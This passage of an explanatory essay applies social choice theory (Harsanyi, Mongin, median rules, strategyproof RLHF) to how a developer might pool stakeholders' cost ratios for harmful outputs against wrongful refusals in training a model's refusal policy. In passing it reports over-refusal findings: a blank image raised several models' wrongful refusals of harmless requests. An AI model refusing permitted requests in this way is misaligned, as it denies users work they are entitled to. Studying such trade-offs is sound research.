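Averaging the two ratios gives 55, or about 32 if the averaging is done on a logarithmic scale. A developer who has no evidence and considers both estimates equally likely to be right can defend 55 as a stopgap, because it corresponds to the expected chance of 0.55%. But if the developer records only the 55, nobody will know which fact was in dispute, or that better figures should move the ratio towards 100 or 10.

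*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) describes one procedure for narrowing disputes of this kind, the probabilistic Delphi method. All experts receive the same dossier of evidence and give estimates with their reasons. They then see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons and revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. The standard last step is to average the estimates with equal weights, which Wilson and colleagues criticise because the result does not represent anyone's belief. They propose that the decision maker start from their own belief and treat the experts' estimates as data, allowing for overlap between experts who reason alike. Five advisers who all rely on one police report would then count for less than five independent sources. On a database of 45 earlier studies, their method outperformed equal weighting.

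Severity also depends partly on facts, such as how much burglars usually take, how long victims remain afraid, and whether a refused locksmith finds the answer elsewhere within a minute. A developer can separate out these facts in the same way as c. The disagreement that remains once the parties share the same evidence is about values.

### The same ratio for opposite reasons

Two parties can also give the same R while disagreeing about both the facts and the values behind it. For example, a homeowners' association might consider a burglary devastating but think burglars rarely pick locks, while an insurer might think they often do but regard a burglary as a routine loss.

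| | Chance of a burglary (c) | Severity (s) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Insurer | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Arithmetic average of each part | 5.05% | 5,050 | 255 |
| Geometric average of each part | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The arithmetic average of the two ratios is 10, but averaging chance and severity separately and then multiplying gives 255. The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether parties who estimate chance highly also estimate severity highly. The covariance is negative here, at −245, because the party that expects fewer burglaries considers each one worse. If the parties agreed on either chance or severity, the covariance would be zero and both methods would give the same result.

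Geometric averages avoid the gap because the geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means. If the developer wants the pooled chances to add up to 1, they need a small correction. The geometric mean is 0.01 for the chances of a burglary and about 0.948 for the chances of no burglary (0.999 and 0.9). Dividing both means by their sum raises the pooled chance of a burglary to 1.04% and R to 10.4.

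The choice of method changes what the model does. At R = 10, answering the lock question has an expected cost of 0.5 and refusing has a cost of 0.95, so both parties want an answer. At R = 255, answering has an expected cost of 12.75, so the model should refuse. For every request with p between about 0.4% and 9%, both parties would answer, but a developer who averages their beliefs and values separately would refuse.

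Mongin's argument in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) implies that the developer need not always follow the parties when they agree. He calls a unanimous preference spurious if people hold it for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a small country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life and welcomes that. The other expects the traditions to survive and wants a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an outsider deciding whether to build the bridge can take reasons only from the people concerned. Since their reasons conflict, their agreement gives the outsider no reason to build it and no reason not to.

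The agreement between the homeowners and the insurer is similarly fragile. If a study convinced both parties that c is 10%, the homeowners' ratio would rise to 1,000 and the insurer's would stay at 10. If it convinced them that c is 0.1%, the homeowners' ratio would stay at 10 and the insurer's would fall to 0.1. Their ratios would differ by a factor of 100 whatever value of c they both accepted.

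### Harsanyi's theorem

The theory behind separate averaging starts with a theorem about people who share the same beliefs. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a rule for combining preferences from three premises. Greaves sets out these premises in modern form in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The premises concern prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Each model a developer could deploy has its own prospect of harmful outputs and wrongful refusals.

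The first premise is that every party ranks prospects by expected utility. Among other things, this requires that when a party ranks three prospects as best, middle and worst, some probability mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Survey respondents with an infinite R fail this condition because they prefer a guaranteed refusal to any chance of a harmful output.

The second premise is that the collective ranking, here the developer's, also follows expected utility. The third is the Pareto principle. If every party considers one prospect at least as good as another, the developer must too. If at least one party also strictly prefers it, the developer must strictly prefer it.

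Harsanyi concluded that the developer's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If all parties are indifferent between two prospects, the developer must be too, so the developer's evaluation can depend only on the parties' expected utilities. An even mixture of two prospects gives each party the average of its two expected utilities, and it must do the same for the developer. The function from the parties' expected utilities to the developer's therefore preserves averages, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) proves a version in which respecting unanimous indifference is enough for a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative. The full Pareto principle makes it possible to choose weights that are all positive.

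Suppose the homeowners and the insurer both accept a chance of 1%, so that their ratios are 100 and 1. Harsanyi's theorem puts the collective ratio between the two, but the exact value depends on the weights, which the theorem doesn't supply. If a wrongful refusal counts equally on both parties' scales, the collective ratio is 50.5. If a burglary counts equally on both, it is about 2. The choice of common unit therefore changes the ratio by a factor of about 25.

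Harsanyi called his theorem's assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). But Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities inferred from choices under risk may not measure well-being, so a sum of them need not be what utilitarians wanted to maximise. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory gave it one. Hosoya shows that if Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem about the intensity of improvements both hold, two seemingly unrelated kinds of utility must coincide, and concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is stronger than it looks. A developer who only wants to respect the parties' choices between error rates doesn't have to settle what well-being means, but still has to justify the weights.

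### What fails when beliefs differ

Harsanyi's parties disagree about how good the outcomes are but not about how likely they are. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare this with roulette, where everyone uses the same probabilities. In a horse race, each bettor uses their own probabilities. The homeowners and the insurer are like the bettors because each has a different c.

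In 1995 Mongin proved that Harsanyi's result no longer holds if each person can have their own probabilities. He kept the Pareto principle and the requirement that every individual and the collective maximise expected utility. The weaker form of the principle covers only unanimous strict preferences. If people differ in both beliefs and values, and some technical conditions hold, this form leads to a kind of dictatorship in which the collective must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. With the stronger form, which Greaves uses, no collective ranking meets all the requirements.

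The proof relies on spurious agreements. In the simplest case, two people disagree about which of two events is more likely and about which of two outcomes is better. One option gives the first outcome if the first event occurs and the second outcome otherwise, and the other option swaps the outcomes. Both people choose the same option, for opposite reasons. Applying the Pareto principle to both spurious and genuine agreements ties the collective to one person's view. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory, any difference in probabilities creates infinitely many spurious agreements if the two people also rank some pair of outcomes differently. The homeowners and the insurer meet this second condition because they disagree about whether one burglary is worse than 1,000 wrongful refusals.

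Geometric averaging therefore does not solve the general problem. It preserves the agreement on R = 10, but it adopts neither party's beliefs nor either party's values, so by Mongin's theorem it must conflict with some other preference that both parties share.

### Restricting the unanimity condition

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond by giving up part of the Pareto principle. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 83%. Each man puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both prefer the duel, but they can't both be right about their chances. With equal weights, the average of the two men's utilities is −2 whoever wins, so a collective that averages values and beliefs separately would prefer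 no duel.

Their restricted condition applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all individuals are indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities and society's utility is a weighted sum of their utilities. The arithmetic method that gave 255 has this form, but a geometric pool of beliefs generally does not.

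The theorem does not require equal weights, or the same weights for beliefs as for values. With other non-negative weights, the collective ratio for the homeowners and the insurer could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1,000. A developer could let criminologists largely determine c and let people affected by burglaries and refusals largely determine s. This division fits an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, which Greaves reports, that people are sovereign over their tastes but their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference.

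Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a white ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both reports can work out that both drew white, making the total two, and should therefore reject the belief they share. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the 2004 condition can commit society to a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. In the urn example, the two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's reports. This is a reason to exchange evidence, as the Delphi method does, before averaging beliefs.

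A later paper, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), would respect a unanimous preference if a single shared belief could justify it for each person. No such belief exists for the duel, because the two men cannot both have more than an 83% chance of winning. One does exist for the lock question. If both parties put c at 0.1%, their ratios would be 10 and 0.1, and both would still want the model to answer. The developer should therefore have the model answer by this test, although separate averaging with equal weights leads to a refusal.

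If c is the only fact in dispute, every agreement about a single request passes the test, because the lowest chance that any party proposed justifies an agreement to answer and the highest justifies an agreement to refuse. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* contains a stricter condition, which limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable and leads back to separate averaging. If society considers a chance of 1% reasonable, the agreement to answer no longer counts, because the homeowners would want a refusal at 1%.

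For a training weight, averaging c and s separately seems better. The weight will apply to many requests over a long period, and new evidence about c may arrive in that time. A developer who has kept c and s apart can update one without asking everyone about the other. If the pooled result overrides a unanimous preference, as 255 does, the developer should still investigate c before training on that result.

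### Base rates

Parties may also disagree about the share of requests that are harmful, which is not part of R but affects whether they will accept a more cautious model. Zhang and colleagues, whose blank image made several models refuse more often, give the ratio at which such a shift breaks even. If π is the share of harmful requests, then

break-even R = ((1 − π)/π) × (added wrongful refusals / prevented harmful outputs).

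Both quantities in the last fraction are changes in percentage points. The first factor, the number of harmless requests per harmful one, converts those changes into a ratio of counts. The fraction is 51/18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was used to calculate the earlier break-even ratios of about 26, 280 and 2,800. It is 34/5 for GPT-4o mini and 23/6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Model | Fraction | π = 10% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
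|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 26 | 280 | 2,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.8 | 35 | 380 | 3,800 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 61 | 670 | 6,800 |

A party with R = 100 should accept the shift on all three models if it believes that 10% of requests are harmful, and reject it on all three if it believes that 1% are. The break-even ratios differ between models by a factor of 2.4, while lowering the assumed share of harmful requests from 10% to 0.1% multiplies every ratio by 111.

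The fractions are uncertain. On GPT-4o mini, the image prevented only five harmful outputs in 100 harmful prompts. One more or one fewer would move the break-even ratio at π = 1% to about 560 or 840. This small denominator is partly why Zhang and colleagues report no single ratio. They also tested an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, that answered only 2% of harmful requests without the image. The image raised its wrongful refusals by 29 points but had almost no harmful outputs to prevent, so no usable ratio exists.

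A developer can estimate π by having people label a random sample of its traffic, although rare harms require large samples. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, and chance will typically move the estimate by about a third. The labellers also have to agree on which requests count as harmful, and their answers depend partly on their values.

Parties should leave their beliefs about base rates out of R, because p already includes them. For example, a regulator whose considered ratio is 9 might suspect that burglars send half of all lock questions, not 5%, and state a ratio of 90 to be safe. If the suspicion is correct, p is 0.5 and the model will refuse even with R = 9. If p is 0.05, a ratio of 90 makes the model refuse a question that the regulator would want it to answer if they knew the true figure.

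## Averages and medians of the stated ratios

The most direct way to turn several stated ratios into one training weight is to take their average or median. The five parties in the lock example stated ratios of 1, 4, 9, 99 and 999. Five common rules combine them as follows.

| Rule | Collective R | Decision threshold | Lock question (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 222 | 0.0045 | Refuse |
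| Geometric mean | 20.4 | 0.047 | Refuse |
| Median | 9 | 0.10 | Answer |
| Average of the thresholds | 5.2 | 0.16 | Answer |
| Harmonic mean | 3.6 | 0.22 | Answer |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five ratios, 1,112, divided by five. The product of the ratios is about 3.56 million, and the geometric mean is its fifth root. The median is the middle ratio. To average the thresholds, the developer converts each ratio R to a threshold, 1/(1 + R), takes the mean, 0.162, and converts it back into a ratio. For the harmonic mean, the developer averages the inverses, 1/R, and inverts the result.

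All five rules use the same stakeholder answers, but the highest result is about 60 times the lowest. The break-even ratio for the lock question is 19, so the choice of rule decides whether the model answers it. The geometric mean is just above 19, so the model would refuse under that rule, but it would answer if any one party lowered its ratio by a third.

### The choice of unit

The arithmetic mean, the average of the thresholds and the harmonic mean are the same calculation in different units. Each adds up the parties' costs, as a utilitarian would. Suppose party i assigns a cost of wᵢ to one wrongful refusal, and therefore wᵢRᵢ to one harmful output. The total cost of a harmful output divided by the total cost of a wrongful refusal is

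R = (w₁R₁ + … + w₅R₅) / (w₁ + … + w₅).

A party's answer determines Rᵢ but not wᵢ, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine wᵢ either. If every party's cost for a refusal is 1, then every wᵢ is 1 and the formula gives the arithmetic mean, 222. If each party's two costs sum to 1, then wᵢ = 1/(1 + Rᵢ), which is the party's threshold, and the result is 5.2. If every party's cost for a harmful output is 1, then wᵢ = 1/Rᵢ and the result is the harmonic mean, 3.6.

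Each of the three conventions favours someone, though all of them sound neutral. If the cost of a wrongful refusal is set to 1 for each of the five parties, their costs for the lock question total 55.6 for answering and 4.75 for refusing. Third parties account for 49.95 of the 55.6, so they decide almost alone that the model refuses. If the cost of a harmful output is set to 1 instead, the totals are 0.25 for answering and 1.30 for refusing, so the model answers. Professional users account for 0.95 of the 1.30.

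Sometimes a developer knows enough to set a common unit. The police adviser and the locksmith disagreed only about facts, so they share a unit and the arithmetic mean of their ratios makes sense. The five parties have no common unit, because a locksmith loses working time when a request is refused and a burglary victim loses nothing.

### Conditions that single out the geometric mean

A developer who knows only the ratios could look for a rule that does not depend on the unit. In 1983 János Aczél and Thomas Saaty found a set of conditions that only the geometric mean meets. Their result concerns the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method in which people state how many times more important one factor is than another. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, give three of the conditions:

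- Unanimity: if everyone states the same ratio, the group's ratio is that ratio.
- Homogeneity: if everyone's ratio becomes t times as large, so does the group's.
- The reciprocal property: if everyone makes the comparison in the opposite direction, the group's ratio turns into its inverse.

Aczél and Saaty also restrict the form of the rule by starting from the axioms for quasi-arithmetic means, as Dijkstra (2011) explains in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*. A quasi-arithmetic mean converts each number with some function, averages the results and converts that average back. The geometric mean uses logarithms, and the harmonic mean uses reciprocals.

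All five rules satisfy unanimity. They differ on the other conditions.

| Rule | Homogeneity | Reciprocal property | Quasi-arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average of the thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | Yes | No | Yes |

Homogeneity is a reasonable requirement here. If a study convinced every party that burglars act on such instructions twice as often as the party had thought, every party's R would double, and the collective ratio should double too. But if the thresholds are averaged, it rises only from 5.2 to 8.9.

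The reciprocal property matters more because an interviewer can ask the question in either direction. If asked how many harmful outputs are as bad as one wrongful refusal, the five parties would answer 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.010 and 0.0010. The arithmetic mean of these answers is 0.27, which corresponds to an R of 3.6. One developer could therefore train with a weight of 222 and another with 3.6 only because they asked the question in opposite directions. The direction doesn't affect the weight implied by the geometric mean, which is 20.4 for one question and 1/20.4 for the other, or by the median, which is 9 and 1/9. A rule whose result depends on the direction is hard to defend unless the developer has independent grounds for a common unit.

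The median meets all three conditions that Forman and Peniwati list, at least for an odd number of parties. With an even number, the usual method of averaging the middle two values breaks the reciprocal property. Without the third parties, for example, the middle ratios are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Averaging their reciprocals, 1/4 and 1/9, and inverting the result gives about 5.5 instead. Using the geometric mean of the middle two, which is 6, restores the property.

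The quasi-arithmetic form is therefore the only requirement that the geometric mean meets and the median does not. Under a quasi-arithmetic mean, every party can move the result by changing its answer. This is attractive if every answer is sincere, but it also gives every party a reason to exaggerate.

### Exaggeration

The next table shows what happens if the third parties raise their ratio from 999 to 9,999, or if the professional users instead lower theirs from 1 to 0.1.

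| Rule | Original ratios | Third parties state 9,999 | Professional users state 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 222 | 2,022 | 222 |
| Geometric mean | 20.4 | 32.4 | 12.9 |
| Median | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average of the thresholds | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.48 |

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high ratios and the harmonic mean to low ones. The geometric mean responds equally to a tenfold change in either direction. It reduces the effect of exaggeration, but one party can still outweigh several others. In an example by Forman and Peniwati, two people consider one option twice as good as another, and a third person considers the other option 99 times as good. The geometric mean favours the third person's option by 2.9 to 1.

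The results change further if every party exaggerates. Suppose the survey accepts ratios from 1 to 10,000 and everyone knows the others' views. Under the arithmetic mean, the third parties, who are the most cautious group, can state 4,991 while the other four groups state 1 to pull the mean down. The mean is then exactly 999, which is the third parties' true ratio, so they have no reason to change their answer, and the others cannot go any lower.

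Under the geometric mean, the professional users, the general users and the developer would state 1, while the regulator and the third parties would state 10,000. The result would be 40, and no party could move it further in the direction it prefers. This result depends on the limits of the survey scale and the number of parties on each side, so the parties' actual ratios matter only in determining which side each party is on.

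Sincere extreme answers cause similar problems. A single infinite ratio makes both the arithmetic and geometric means infinite, and a single ratio of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. Extreme answers affect the median only by lying above or below the middle, so it can still be calculated when a survey reply is recorded as "above 10,000".

### Why parties have no reason to lie under a median

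A rule is strategyproof if no party gains by misreporting its view. When the median is 9, the regulator, whose true ratio is 99, changes nothing by stating 9,999, because both numbers lie above the median. It can move the median only by stating less than 9, which lowers it. The general users, whose true ratio is 4, want a lower median, but stating 0.1 changes nothing and stating 50 would raise the median to 50.

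This reasoning requires each party to have single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has one favourite ratio and likes other ratios less the further they lie from it in either direction. Parties that want to minimise their expected costs have such preferences if the model follows the threshold rule. For example, the developer, with R = 9, wants the model to answer requests with p below 1/10. At a collective ratio of 20, the model refuses those with p between 1/21 and 1/10. At a ratio of 50, it also refuses those between 1/51 and 1/21, which is worse for the developer. A company that could advertise either the most permissive or the safest assistant on the market, but had no use for anything in between, would not have single-peaked preferences.

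Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits him with showing that the median is strategyproof and would win a majority vote against any other value. Here the median of 9 would win because the professional users, the general users and the developer prefer it to any higher ratio, and the developer, the regulator and the third parties prefer it to any lower one. The median also resists coordinated answers. For example, it stays at 9 if the regulator and the third parties agree to exaggerate.

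Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules with this kind of protection in which each party reports only its favourite value. He called a rule efficient if no other value would suit some party better without suiting another worse. He proved that if such a rule is strategyproof, efficient and treats all parties alike, it must take the median of the parties' answers and a set of fixed ballots, which are numbers chosen in advance. There must be fewer fixed ballots than parties.

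With five parties, the developer may add up to four fixed ballots. Spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 puts them at 6.3, 40, 251 and 1,585. Adding the parties' answers gives nine numbers: 1, 4, 6.3, 9, 40, 99, 251, 999 and 1,585. Their median is 40. The parties reached the same result under the geometric mean by exaggerating as much as the survey allowed, but here they can reach it by answering truthfully.

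Evenly spaced fixed ballots also give the version of Moulin's rule that satisfies proportionality, which Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) discuss in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. If two of five parties choose the top of the scale and the other three choose the bottom, the result lies two fifths of the way up, whereas a plain median would be at the bottom.

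The fixed ballots bring back some of the arbitrariness of choosing a unit. If the scale ran from 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 10,000, the ballots would move and the result would fall from 40 to 16. The model would then answer the lock question instead of refusing it. The developer should set the scale before seeing anyone's ratio and explain the choice publicly.

### Intensity and the people who bear the harm

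A median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far an answer lies from the middle, whether or not the answer is sincere. If the regulator and the third parties both lowered their ratios to 10, the median would still be 9. It would also stay at 9 if burglary victims reported convincing new evidence that break-ins leave people afraid for years.

This is a serious objection when a minority suffers most of the harm. With R = 9, the model answers all lock questions with p = 0.05. Out of every 1,000 such questions, 50 come from burglars. The third parties consider these 50 answers as bad as 49,950 wrongful refusals, but their view has no effect because three of the five parties stated ratios of 9 or less. Two of those three are groups of users who benefit from the answers.

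The argument for the median is that the developer cannot directly observe how strongly each party feels. A party that can gain influence by exaggerating will do so, and the developer may not be able to tell a frightened victim from a skilled lobbyist. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, give as a reason to prefer the median to the average that it limits any single voter's influence.

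The choice between the geometric mean and the median depends on how the developer obtains the ratios. If an interviewer elicits them from a large random sample of burglary victims, no respondent has much influence and few will know the aggregation rule. This favours the geometric mean, which uses information that a median would discard. If five organisations each submit one number and know how the developer will combine them, they will be strongly tempted to exaggerate, so a median with fixed ballots seems safer.

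### Several kinds of harm

A developer may want to compare many kinds of harmful output with one another as well as with refusals. The median ratios can then be inconsistent with each other. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman give an example in which three voters compare kinds of environmental damage.

| | One acre of forest, in gallons of gasoline | One gallon of gasoline, in bags of trash | One acre of forest, in bags of trash |
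|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's ratios are consistent, because the first two numbers in a row multiply to the third, but the medians are not, since 200 × 2 is 400, not 300. The same thing could happen if forest stood for telling a stalker someone's address, gasoline for telling a burglar how to open a lock, and trash for a wrongful refusal. Going by the medians, answering the stalker would be as bad as 300 wrongful refusals when the two are compared directly, but as bad as 400 when each is compared with answering the burglar.

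A developer can avoid the contradiction by asking only how each harm compares with a wrongful refusal. The collective ratios are then 300 and 2, which implies that answering the stalker is 150 times as bad as answering the burglar. These two ratios are enough to decide whether to answer a request. But when the developer has to choose between the harms, for example when deciding which to reduce first, the comparison between them matters, and the median voter would put that ratio at 200 rather than 150.

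*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) looks for a rule that uses all the comparisons and always gives a consistent result. The simplest candidate chooses the consistent set of numbers with the smallest total distance from the votes. In the example, it chooses 200, 1.5 and 300, at a total distance of 602.5. It keeps the two large numbers at their medians and changes the small one, because changing a small number adds less to the total distance.

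But the units determine which numbers are large. If the voters measure forest in much smaller plots, so that all the forest figures fall by a factor of 10,000, this rule gives 2 instead of 1.5 for gasoline against trash. The unit for forest should not affect a comparison that does not involve forest. Reversing the direction of some comparisons can cause the same problem.

The logarithmic distance-based rule measures distances between logarithms instead, so a factor of two counts the same whether it separates 1 from 2 or 100 from 200. To derive the rule, Conitzer and colleagues first assume that the total disagreement is a sum over voters and comparisons, and that with only two activities the rule always picks the median. These conditions require a distance of the form |g(x) − g(y)|, where g is a function that always rises or always falls. They then require that a change of units leave the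 disagreement on each comparison unchanged. With g(1) set to zero, this gives g(kx) = g(k) + g(x), which only logarithms satisfy under these conditions.

The rule does not select a single set of ratios in the forest example. The medians are inconsistent by a factor of 4/3, and correcting any one of them by that factor counts as an equally large change. The sets 150, 2 and 300; 200, 1.5 and 300; and 200, 2 and 400 are therefore tied, as is any set that divides the correction among the three comparisons. A developer would need another principle to choose among them.

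In an example from *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019), two of three voters consider a unit of gasoline twice as bad as a unit of trash, and the third considers it half as bad. One solution that minimizes total disagreement adopts the third voter's ratio, against the majority, to stay consistent with the voters' views on deforestation. The paper's faster algorithm makes the rule practical for thousands of activities but doesn't remove this difficulty.

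Geometric means never cause such inconsistencies. In the forest example they are 182, 1.82 and 330, and the first two multiply to the third. This set is also one of the tied solutions under the logarithmic rule. Dijkstra shows that the agreement is no accident. Suppose that a rule combines each comparison in the same way, always stays between the lowest and highest judgment, and turns consistent judgments into consistent ones. With two experts, the combined judgment σ must then satisfy

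σ(x₁, y₁) × σ(x₂, y₂) = σ(x₁x₂, y₁y₂).

Taking logarithms turns this into an equation whose only well-behaved solutions are weighted sums, so σ must be a weighted geometric mean. Dijkstra's argument does not rely on the reciprocal property, so it is a separate reason to use geometric means when there are several harms.

When a harm has several parts, the median and the geometric mean can give different results depending on whether they are applied to each part or to the total. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman describe three voters who divide the harm of gasoline into global warming and energy dependence, measured in bags of trash. The first voter puts the two harms at 2 and 1, the second at 1 and 2, and the third at 1 and 1. The median for each part is 1, which adds up to 2, but the voters' totals are 3, 3 and 2, which have a median of 3. The gap is smaller for the geometric mean, which gives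 2.5 when applied to the parts and 2.6 when applied to the totals. Of the three methods, only the arithmetic mean gives the same result, 2.7, both ways.

Whoever decides how to divide a harm into parts can influence the result, as Conitzer, Brill and Freeman point out. A developer faces this problem when dividing the harm of a burglary into lost property and lasting fear. A sensible precaution is to ask the parties about the whole harm and use the parts only to check their answers.

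Combining separate judgments can even override a unanimous view. In a further example by Forman and Peniwati, three people compare two options on three equally important criteria. Each person prefers the second option overall, but two of the criteria each have one extreme judgment in favour of the first. Taking the geometric mean of the judgments on each criterion makes the first option win. This cannot happen with one harm and one ratio, because all five rules give a result between the lowest and highest stated ratios, so the model will answer a request if every party wants it to.

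### Minorities under averaging

The examples so far give each party one ratio. In practice, a developer might ask thousands of people to judge cases, estimate how much each person cares about various features of the cases, and average the estimates. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

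Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what this averaging does to a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each group's preferences form an arrow of length 1 whose direction shows how much the group cares about each feature. The average of the two arrows, weighted by group size, determines the decision in every case. The larger the angle between the arrows, the more cases the groups disagree about.

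A minority of 30% prevails in fewer than 30% of the disputed cases, even if everyone answers honestly, because the average arrow lies closer to the majority's arrow than the group sizes suggest. The share of disputed cases the minority wins equals the angle between the majority's arrow and the average arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. This share falls as the groups disagree more, from 29.6% when their arrows are 30 degrees apart to 26% at 90 degrees, 13% at 150 degrees and about 4% at 170 degrees.

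Strategic answers make this worse because the majority can misreport its preferences so that the average matches exactly what it wants. Feffer and co-authors prove that in any stable outcome, where neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Feffer (2023) adds that such an outcome exists only if the majority is sufficiently larger than the minority and their preferences are sufficiently close. Otherwise, the groups may keep changing their reports.

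The larger group wins here because fixing the length of every arrow at 1 limits how much any group can exaggerate. Under the arithmetic mean there is no such limit, and a party can state a ratio of 4,991, so exaggeration favours the most cautious party, even if it is alone, as shown earlier. For the five parties, arrows of length 1 would give a collective ratio of 4.4, and the third parties would have little influence.

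The percentages themselves do not apply to refusals. Feffer and colleagues assume that cases are equally likely to point in any direction, but a model's requests may cluster at particular probabilities of harm. If all the disputed requests have p = 0.05, any single ratio decides every dispute in favor of one side.

Developers can favour the majority without explicitly averaging anything. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared several ways of making decisions from Moral Machine data, including training one model on everyone's combined answers. This model performed much like approval voting, which suggests that it leaned towards majority and plurality opinions. A refusal classifier trained on pooled labels might do the same, although the experiment did not test refusals.

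Feffer and colleagues also consider adopting the preferences of one person chosen at random. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and a 30% minority has its preferences adopted 30% of the time on average. With the five parties, the model would refuse the lock question with a probability of two fifths. But as Feffer notes, people may not want a stranger's views to decide the outcome, even if everyone had the same chance of being chosen.

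### Strategic labelers in reinforcement learning

Many developers train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to estimate the reward that the model will maximise. Labelers who want more or fewer refusals can influence that reward by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage such misreporting can do and proposes a method based on medians.

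In one of their examples, two labelers each care about a different feature of a response. Response A scores 0.5 on both features. Response B scores 0.75 on the first labeler's feature and 0 on the second's. A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, so a system that maximises the sum should choose it. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. A's reported total then falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the system chooses B. In more extreme cases, a single strategic labeler can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

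Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k labelers can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. This is because, by a classic theorem in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. There are always situations in which such a rule turns out badly for almost everyone.

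Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by adding assumptions. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of reward weights that best explains a labeler's choices. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the weights that each labeler gives to the features of a response.
2. Surround each estimate with a region that probably contains the labeler's true weights.
3. Take the median for each feature separately, for every combination of weights in these regions.
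4. Score each possible model by the worst of these medians, and choose the model with the best score.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift a median and let a labeler gain slightly by lying. The gain is at most on the order of κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the models the developer could choose. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit if coverage stayed the same.

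The loss in average benefit has two parts. The first is of order k√(d/n), multiplied by a similar measure of coverage, and shrinks as labelers make more comparisons. The second is of order √(d/k) and shrinks only as the number of labelers grows, so the method suits hundreds of labelers better than five organisations. The second part also depends on the median being close to the average. The five stated ratios have a median of 9 and a mean of 222, so a developer should check for skewed opinions before relying on this guarantee.

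The guarantees also assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, which fits the refusal problem badly. If the features are the rates of harmful outputs and wrongful refusals, some available model would have to reach the lowest possible rate of both. Everyone would choose that model, so nobody would need a cost ratio. For a single ratio, Moulin's theorem provides exact strategyproofness without this assumption.

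### Unequal weights for the parties

All the calculations above weight the five parties equally, but a developer could choose to give more weight to parties that bear the harm, have more expertise or represent more people. With weights that sum to one, the weighted geometric mean is the product of the ratios, each raised to the power of its party's weight. The weighted median is the ratio at which the running total of the weights, counted from the lowest ratio up, first passes one half.

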